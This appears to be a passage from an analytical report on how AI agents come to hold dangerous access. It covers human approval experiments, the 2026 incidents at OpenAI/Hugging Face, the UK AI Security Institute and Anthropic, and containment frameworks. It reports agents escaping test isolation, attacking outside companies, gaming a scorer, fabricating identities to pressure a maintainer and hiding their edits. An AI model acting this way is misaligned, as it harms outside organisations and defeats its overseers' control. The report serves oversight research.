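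In one study, 36 people with at least basic programming skills each completed six short tasks with an AI agent's help. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, contained an error that made an automatic test fail in another third, and contained a hidden error that the test did not catch in the rest. The researchers had warned participants that passing the test did not guarantee correct code, but participants still missed 43 of the 71 hidden errors with a usable result, or 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five, so confidence was a poor warning sign. Time spent was a better one, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

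Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people do not seem to learn to supervise agents just by using them.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden error came straight after a task in which the test had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent had produced one correct piece of code in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Eleven cases are too few to be sure of the size of this drop. If the drop is real, operators probably can't rely on a near miss to keep staff alert for months. Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier code performed. Prompt feedback may work better than a visible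 failure, though practice could also explain the gain.

Automation bias may not explain all of this. Dissanayake and colleagues did not ask anyone to check the same code without an agent, or to check code that supposedly came from a colleague. Some of the errors were simply hard to find, and success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The experiment does show that people who are trying to do a task well, and know that the automatic test is limited, can still hand over faulty work with high confidence. Managers who judge an agent by how confident its supervisors feel would overrate it, which is one of the mistakes that lead people to widen a system's access.

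### What people approve when an agent asks

Approving an agent's request gives it new access, while overlooking its mistake does not by itself do so. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 scripted actions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the day's stated goals.

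Participants worked under one of three arrangements. Some decided on every action, while others decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. The rest began by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Arrangement | Participants | Share of overreaching requests that people approved when asked | Share of overreaching actions that went ahead |
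|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 40% | 40% |
| AI reviewer refers some actions to the person | 44 | 46% | 46% |
| Person writes standing rules first | 35 | 67% | 60% |

Standing rules, which were meant to give people more control, gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates that people with standing rules blocked overreaching actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than people who decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then said yes when the assistant asked, so the rules rarely determined whether an action went ahead. People in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, but they still felt about as much in control as everyone else.

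The AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, as intended, but people approved almost half of them. Even when an automatic check refers the right requests to people, the operator's protection depends on how well those people decide.

Approval was sometimes reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even if the participant wanted it. The money and messages were also imaginary, and a session took about eleven minutes. Late in the study, Yan assigned all new participants to the standing-rules group, so assignment was not fully random. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people will readily grant an agent access that their task does not need, but weaker evidence about which arrangement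 is best.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and their performance declined over a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The automatic check's performance did not decline. An approval requirement that works in a short trial may therefore provide almost no protection later in a long session.

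Yan's participants refused most of the overreaching requests when they decided on every action, whereas Anthropic's testers refused hardly any. Differences in the requests probably explain much of the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had regular reminders to pay attention. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, and only one in the whole session was dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of a browser game missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. That figure is rough because the game had no comparison group and anyone could play, but the players knew they were looking for threats. Dangerous requests would be rarer at a real company than in any of these settings, and people might expect them even less.

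OpenAI has a second AI agent review requests from its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer approves around 99% of them, slightly more than the 97% of requests that Claude Code's users approve. Only an experiment that plants dangerous requests can distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. With the AI reviewer, Codex sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. If developers respond to the weakness of human approval by removing most of it, experiments on human overseers will cover a shrinking share of what agents do.

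### Persuading people to grant access

An agent might also persuade people to give it access. Uuk and colleagues found two experiments on persuasion that met their criteria. Salvi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how persuasive an AI model is, and Benton and colleagues tested whether several models could sabotage decisions people made under time pressure. The models did better than the baseline in both experiments, and Uuk and colleagues rated both "weakly plausible". They thought the trial's participants were too similar to one another for its result to generalise well, and that the sabotage test covered only a narrow part of persuasion.

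Neither experiment measured whether a system can get people to grant permissions they would otherwise refuse, which is what matters most here. Getting an engineer to waive an approval requirement may be harder than changing someone's opinion, because the engineer may have colleagues to consult and a job to lose. But a persuasive agent at work could have months to build trust, while an experiment might allow it only minutes.

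Yan's results suggest that AI agents may often not need to persuade people to approve overreaching actions. The permission requests described each action neutrally, without recommending it, yet people who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Any study of persuasion would have to show that it raises approval above the rate for neutral requests. An investigator who finds that people approved dangerous access should also not assume that the agent manipulated them.

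### Artificial tasks and real use

A controlled experiment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to what they changed. Qu and colleagues removed one statement from otherwise identical instructions and agents overstepped more often, so the missing statement was the cause. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether asking for permission prevents overstepping. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, but the agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. To test the effect of asking, researchers would have to randomly choose which agents are required to ask. Reports of real incidents, including those of summer 2026, also lack a controlled comparison.

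An experiment can establish what causes a behaviour without showing how often it happens elsewhere. The tests of overstepping probably overstate how often agents do it in ordinary work. Qu and colleagues kept a task only if a reckless agent would trip more of its traps than a cautious one, and most everyday jobs contain no traps. But the tests may understate what agents would do over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues gave each run five minutes, while an agent that works for days has more chances to collect access and more use for it. Models may also have behaved better because they recognised the test. Azarm and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' written reasoning, but this method would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

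Experiments on people can also err in either direction. Paid testers may care less about the outcome than real staff, but they also know they are being studied, which tends to make people more careful. Yan's participants were clearly more cautious than real users in one respect. They chose "allow" for only 10 of their 140 standing rules, or 7%, while about half of the people who use Claude Code from a command line have written rules that let it act without asking. Those users have seen far more requests than an eleven-minute session contains. Short experiments may therefore miss the process by which people come to grant lasting access.

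The findings about people should last longer than those about models. New models arrive every few months, and a rate measured on Claude Opus 4.6 may no longer hold for its successors, while people's attention changes more slowly. But the quality of the work people have to check does change. As agents make fewer obvious mistakes, people will see fewer of the visible failures that seemed to sharpen their attention in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, and the remaining mistakes will be harder to find.

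### Testing both sides together

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers let only one side behave freely:

| Study | The AI side | The human side |
|---|---|---|
| Azarm and colleagues | Seven models acting freely | Scripted messages |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four models acting freely | A simulated user |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | An agent with planted errors | 36 programmers |
| Yan | A scripted assistant | 113 members of the public |
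| Anthropic | Planted dangerous commands | 1,053 paid testers |

The sabotage test by Benton and colleagues comes closest to an exception, since real models tried to influence real people. But it tested models' ability to affect people's decisions, not whether an agent with an ordinary job would try to get more access from its supervisor.

The separation hides an important interaction. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user refused every proposal that went beyond the original instructions, so an agent that asked first always got the right answer. They note that real people may be unavailable, tire of confirming, or be swayed by how an agent frames its request. Yan's human participants approved between 40% and 67% of such requests. If Zhang and colleagues' agents had asked people like these, some of the overstepping that asking seemed to prevent would have gone ahead with permission. An agent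 that always asks may therefore move access from the AI-led pathway to the human-led one without reducing the total very much.

Researchers could use existing methods to test how much access an AI agent seeks and how readily people grant it. They would give a working agent a job that is easier with extra access, and give its supervisors something real to lose. For a randomly chosen half of the supervisors, the software would replace the agent's requests with neutral descriptions of the same actions. The number of requests would indicate how much access the agent seeks, and approvals in the neutral group would indicate how much people grant without seeing the agent's own wording. The difference between the two groups would measure how much that wording sways supervisors. The study would need to run for weeks, because the agent's opportunities and the supervisors' habits both take time to develop.

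## Incidents in which AI systems exceeded their access

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Neither the people nor the AI was scripted, unlike in most of the experiments. Staff decided what to allow and what to monitor, and the agents then did things no one had asked for. The incidents are therefore the best evidence so far of how the human-led and AI-led pathways combine in practice.

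### How OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a set of 898 tasks to measure how well its models can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, a model must attack a target program in a specified way. To find out the most a model can do, the company runs the tests without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse in the July 2026 tests. In a fuller report in August, OpenAI added that the agents ran without the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that its products use.

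OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they could all use an internal service that supplied software, and they had the same login details for it. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

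The agents began to exceed these limits in the spring. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a file it could not obtain left a note in the shared service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over the service.

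In July, agents went much further. They were on the internet again by 8 July, and two days later they had working login details belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 13 July they had administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's live systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents took about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed.

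OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the tests, but the people on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the next day investigators found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

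OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet see the significance of the message board, and that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An odd note in a training run and a crashed service would normally go to different teams, and someone would have to connect the two to recognise that an agent was widening its own access.

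Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led to an investigation, which connected the attack to the company's agents a day later. The alert came from further break-ins inside OpenAI that were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out that they were responsible.

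The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained live credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. During the attack, agents used four accounts on four other services. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached a release. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

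OpenAI stopped the tests, ended all work with the research model and locked away its files. It also paused some AI training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports. It has since restricted its research systems' internet access and put high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network isolation. It has also extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

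Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and for the details of the attack to be released for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. By then, two members of the US Congress had cited the incident in a bill, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

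### How OpenAI explains it

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that seldom gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments.

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work, and some were allowed to work far longer than its products permit.

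Training had encouraged similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to read the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating, and attempts to probe surrounding systems, became more common over the training runs behind the research model. Some of that training took place during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Missing the signs in May may therefore have allowed the model to keep practising what it later did to Hugging Face.

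After the incident, OpenAI tested how much difference its ordinary safeguards would have made. The instructions and software that surround the models in its products could cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test setups. If the results are even roughly right, people greatly increased the risk by switching these safeguards off.

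### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

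OpenAI says the hundreds of agents that attacked another company were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

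The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. One agent refused to take part, and some held back from particular steps. For instance, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

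Several agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part in it.

This cooperation makes a low rate of power-seeking per job less reassuring, because agents on other jobs can use what one agent gains. One agent found working login details and posted them where every other agent on the board could use them. With thousands of agents running at once, an operator would have to worry about what the most successful one could find and share.

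OpenAI did not end the attack either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity had already dropped when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The investigators were not paid, and they say they disclosed any removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. But OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could redact anything that was not public. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They often adopted the point of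 view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators cannot rule out that the analysing agents lied.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because its earlier experience had not clearly shown that they needed this instruction.

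In 10 of the 122 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, though they did not break out of their test environment or try to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

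The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. Several cases came close to causing harm. A careful maintainer protected the project, as did a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither worked for AISI or had agreed to be part of its safeguards.

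AISI found that some prompts gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. As in OpenAI's tests, agents seem to have turned to forbidden methods because the task appeared impossible. But in some runs the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed for a legitimate solution, so better task design would not have prevented every violation.

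AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The grid operator faces the same problem when a new model inherits an old permission. In July, the agents used access AISI had already given them, but the models had since become able to invent people and put pressure on a stranger. AISI exists to track what new models can do, so a power company without that expertise would probably be slower to reconsider.

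AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in such exercises, and staff must now justify it each time. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task as intended.

### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the exercises, and Anthropic had switched off its usual protections against misuse. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

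In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued each time after identifying the system as real. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library to target a fictional company. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security firm, and the model used that firm's credentials to get further into the firm's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, identified it as unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

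Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and found the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the incident affecting it. In July, Anthropic considered the attack by Opus 4.7 the most harmful, because the model had obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

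In its September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It had since rerun the models from points in the original sessions and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

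The reruns also weakened the most hopeful finding from July, that Anthropic's newest model, the research model, had stopped by itself. Anthropic had taken some comfort from this, but the model kept attacking in most reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

The first search missed a fourth case because it left out some runs. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model broke into an outside system after it was unable to abort its task, so a simple way to give up might have prevented the break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

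Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training. The company also built a system that blocks an agent's attempts to leave a test environment as they happen. Outside testers must now keep the internet off by default, confirm that it is off before each test, and check that every task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions rather than facts. A model told that it "has no internet access" can treat any real website as part of the simulation, whereas an instruction not to use the internet applies even if the model believes the website is simulated.

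### Two smaller cases from 2025

In the best-known earlier cases, agents misused access that people had knowingly given them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent could change the live database, but Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. It deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore it. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit then began to separate the databases that agents work on from the live ones.

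That February, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* had asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a user's behalf, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything. Fowler found out after the order had gone through. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it would improve the safeguard.

Both agents used access they already had, and only their compliance with instructions would have prevented what they did. Replit responded by replacing the instruction with a technical barrier. The same remedy would at most have delayed the agents at OpenAI in 2026, because they got past technical barriers.

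### What people chose and what the systems added

People's choices made every one of these incidents possible. In the 2026 cases, people switched off safeguards, told the models to attack something, and often gave them targets that the models could not reach by permitted means. People at OpenAI also let the tests resume after finding that an intruder had controlled a shared service. None of this was reckless by the standards of the time. Developers commonly test models without safeguards because they need to see a model's full ability to prepare for it.

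But the systems also did a great deal that nobody had chosen. The clearest case is OpenAI, where staff had withheld internet access and kept agents apart, and the agents undid both decisions. At AISI the agents gained almost no access, but they acted deceptively. The Anthropic cases lie in between, because nobody meant to give the models internet access, but the models did not have to overcome a barrier to get it. These cases belong to the AI-led pathway by definition, though they are much weaker evidence of what a system can do than cases where it broke through a barrier.

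Whether an incident counts as human-led or AI-led also depends on whose permission is considered. The attack combined both pathways from OpenAI's perspective, but it was entirely AI-led from Hugging Face's, because Hugging Face had given OpenAI's agents no access and had no say in OpenAI's tests. An organisation can therefore restrict its own AI systems carefully and still be affected by another organisation's choices.

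Changing either the safeguards or the model can make a large difference. OpenAI's figures suggest that restoring ordinary safeguards around the same models cuts their tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic compared different models in the same simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. The two results come from different tests, so they cannot show whether the safeguards or the model matters more. But 30% is far too high to rely on the model alone, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents either.

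The incidents also bear on how dangerous an AI-led state of vulnerability would be. The agents at OpenAI took access that nobody gave them in order to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the intruder issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. These agents were misaligned, but their goals look too narrow to lead to a catastrophe. The simple argument that an AI-led state is far riskier than a human-led one assumes that only badly misaligned agents take forbidden access. Since agents with ordinary aims also take it, they are more likely to get such access than that argument implies, but disaster may be less likely to follow.

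None of the incidents came close to bounded loss of control, and on Apollo Research's scale they are deviations. What they share with a state of vulnerability is that, for a time, the people in charge were wrong about what their own systems could reach:

| Case | How the agents got internet access | Time until the organisation running the test knew | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | Agents got past barriers | About 10 days | An alert about a different break-in |
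| AISI | Staff granted it | 3 days | Unusual outgoing data |
| Anthropic, three cases | Open by mistake | Up to about 3 months | A search of old records |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Open by mistake | About 7 months | A second look at old records |

The delays were longest where the connection was open by mistake. An agent that uses a connection nobody knows is open may not set off the alarms that breaking through a barrier might.

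### How much weight the cases can bear

The 2026 disclosures all concern cybersecurity tests, where being told to attack something makes an agent much more likely to behave harmfully than it would be in an office or a power station. No usable rate can be calculated from them either. Agents overstepped in 8% of runs at AISI, while Anthropic's first search found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task, whereas many of the runs Anthropic searched may never have had internet access.

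METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Which cases are known depends on who has looked for them. Anthropic did not know of its own cases until another company's disclosure prompted a search, and a developer that has not searched its records cannot rule out similar ones.

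The organisations responsible also wrote much of the evidence. They disclosed a lot that embarrassed them, which counts in their favour, but their accounts changed. OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had found the activity internally and did not mention the signs in May. Anthropic withdrew its claim about what its models believed after about six weeks. METR wants outside experts to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. METR and Anthropic have agreed on an independent investigation of at least eight weeks, and AISI intends to have METR review its case as well.

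The hardest question is whether the agents knew that their acts were real. AISI describes its evidence as mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were outside their task, which is the strongest evidence of knowing disobedience in any of these cases. Mythos 5's statements and behaviour give conflicting evidence. More tests may not settle the question, because Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in tests only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

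An agent's beliefs don't change the damage to the people whose systems it enters, but they matter a great deal to anyone trying to stop it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the model's reasoning, it also concluded that nothing real was at stake.

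## Safeguards and laws for each pathway

The most direct way to avoid a state of vulnerability is to limit the access people give AI systems. Stix and colleagues propose doing this with the DAP framework, which stands for deployment context, affordances and permissions. It changes a system's surroundings rather than its capabilities or propensities, because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous, or at what level.

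AI companies have set different thresholds for automated AI research. When the playbook appeared, Anthropic's first threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control, and a regulator could not easily convert one into the other. It would be easier for a regulator to ask a utility why its forecasting agent needs to be able to switch power lines.

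### Limiting an ordinary agent's access

Under the framework, an operator first decides whether the deployment context is high-stakes and works out how a failure could spread to connected systems. The operator then considers whether the task requires each affordance and permission and what harm each would make possible, removes those the task does not need, and narrows the rest. Stix and colleagues would reject a few uses, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

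The worked example is an agent that manages an email inbox. Its owner plans to let it use the internet, view the calendar and all the files on the computer, read, send and delete messages, and download attachments. The agent doesn't need the internet to answer email. It doesn't need to delete messages either, since it can tidy the inbox by archiving them, which the owner can undo.

The owner can narrow most of what remains. The agent might attach files only from a folder that the owner fills, see when the owner is busy but not why, and download only a few low-risk file types. It might also see only the conversation it is answering, so it cannot leak anything from another. With that last limit, however, the agent could no longer use what a client wrote last month in a different conversation.

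These limits work whatever the catalyst is. An agent that cannot open its owner's tax records cannot leak them, whether it has a misaligned goal or a software fault. The owner only has to predict what the agent could access if it failed, not how it might fail.

Sending email is harder to restrict because it is the agent's job. Stix and colleagues suggest that the owner could approve each message first, but the experiments on approval requests suggest that many owners would soon stop reading closely. The owner must also decide whether the agent may ask for more access, for example to search old messages. Such requests make the agent more useful, but an owner may agree without considering the implications. The example also leaves out attackers who might email the agent malicious instructions.

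Stix and colleagues advise repeating the review if a more capable model replaces the old one or if the inbox starts to carry more confidential material. Repeat reviews would also have caught the grid agent's old emergency permission.

### Why limits protect one pathway better than the other

The framework directly affects the human-led pathway, because that pathway consists of people's decisions about access. If the grid managers decide that the agent does not need authority to switch lines, and keep to that decision, they have not taken that pathway.

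Limits on an agent's affordances help less directly on the AI-led pathway. An agent with fewer affordances has fewer ways to extend its reach, but the limits protect people only as long as the agent cannot get past them. Reviewers of affordances might have flagged the internal service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, but only if they had considered what hundreds of agents could do with it together.

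Stix and colleagues expect limits to have a "demonstrable effect" on risk, but they do not measure that effect, and they leave the question of which safeguards work to future research. The available measurements cover ordinary overstepping rather than catastrophe. Safeguards greatly reduced overstepping in OpenAI's preliminary tests and in Qu and colleagues' study of coding agents.

Such safeguards reduce usefulness to varying degrees. The coding software that stopped to ask finished about as many tasks as its rival. Among Anthropic's business customers, however, those who replaced manual approvals with an automatic check got more done than those who did not, so waiting for people probably reduces output more in real companies than it did for agents in a laboratory. Neither result is much help to an operator deciding on limits for a power grid, because nobody has published a comparable measurement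 for critical infrastructure.

### Why the limits may weaken

Stix and colleagues think the framework will work now and in the near future but may not last, for two reasons. The first is that the rewards for wider access will grow. Suppose limits always cost an operator a tenth of what an agent could earn. If the agent could earn $1 million a year, the operator gives up $100,000. If a later model could earn $100 million, the operator gives up $10 million, and a competitor without limits has that much more to spend.

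The second reason is that future systems may persuade or compel people to grant more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody can foresee. Stix and colleagues present this as a longer-term problem. Part of it has already happened, as OpenAI's agents got past their barriers less than eight months after the playbook was published. There is much less evidence on persuasion.

The human-led and AI-led pathways need different remedies. A rule that binds every competitor could keep limits in place when each company alone would be tempted to drop them. That rule would not stop a system that can get through the limits. Stopping such a system requires stronger barriers, or monitoring that catches the attempt.

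### The argument that loss of control will follow

If the limits give way, society reaches a state of vulnerability, after which a catalyst either eventually occurs or never does. Stix and colleagues consider it highly improbable that none ever would, because every system involved would have to stay aligned and free of serious faults for its whole working life. They add that nobody could prove in advance that the systems would do so, since people usually discover a new kind of fault only when it happens.

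If a catalyst occurs, safeguards may hold off loss of control for a time, but a safeguard that worked last year may fail after the system or its access changes. Stix and colleagues conclude that every deployment is "a roll of the dice".

Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a complex system will never fail. This is very plausible and a good reason for caution, but it doesn't follow that a disastrous failure is likely. They reach that second claim partly through the precautionary principle, which is a rule for acting under uncertainty, not evidence about what will happen. Showing that loss of control is likely would require numbers that they do not provide.

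Invented numbers can at least show which assumptions decide the result. Suppose that 50 AI systems each have enough access to cause loss of control, that each has a 0.1% chance of a catalyst every year, that these chances are independent, and that every catalyst leads to loss of control. Over 20 years, the 50 systems run for 1,000 system-years, and the chance of at least one loss of control is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

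A risk that looks negligible for any one system in any one year becomes more likely than not. But the result changes a great deal if any of the assumptions does:

| Assumptions | Chance of loss of control within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 50 independent systems, each with a 0.1% chance of a catalyst per year | 63% |
| The chance per system halves every year | About 10% |
| The chance per system halves every year, but the number of systems doubles | 63% |
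| All 50 systems run on one model and fail together | 2%, but all 50 fail at once |
| Safeguards contain nine catalysts in ten | About 10% |
| People withdraw the dangerous access after five years | 22% |

If the yearly chance of loss of control keeps halving, the total chance never passes about 10%, however long people wait. A state of vulnerability will then probably not end in loss of control. That outcome becomes certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit.

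Even then, "eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose that the chance per system falls to half its original value in the second year, a third in the third year, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. The total then approaches 100%, as Stix and colleagues would predict, but it is about 16% after 20 years and takes roughly 590,000 years to reach 50%. In practice, the risk therefore depends on how quickly developers make systems more reliable compared with how quickly people deploy them in dangerous positions.

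A shared model is more troubling than it looks from the 2% figure. Fifty utilities that bought the same model could all have the same fault, and a utility in trouble could not rely on its neighbours for help. The expected number of failed systems is the same as when they fail independently, but the failures happen together. But a developer who finds the fault in one place can repair it everywhere, provided somebody notices it before it does serious damage.

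The calculation also stops at the first loss of control. That is right for strict loss of control, from which nobody recovers. But people can contain a bounded loss of control, though at great cost, and might then withdraw access from every similar system. The 63% figure covers regional disasters as well as human extinction, so it is not the probability of extinction.

### Avoiding the state or containing the catalyst

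Stix and colleagues say the most robust course is to avoid a state of vulnerability, but elsewhere in the playbook they call this implausible, given the economic and strategic pressure to deploy. Much therefore depends on their second choice, keeping loss of control in "a perennial state of suspension". People would act as though a catalyst could occur at any time, and they would contain its effects indefinitely.

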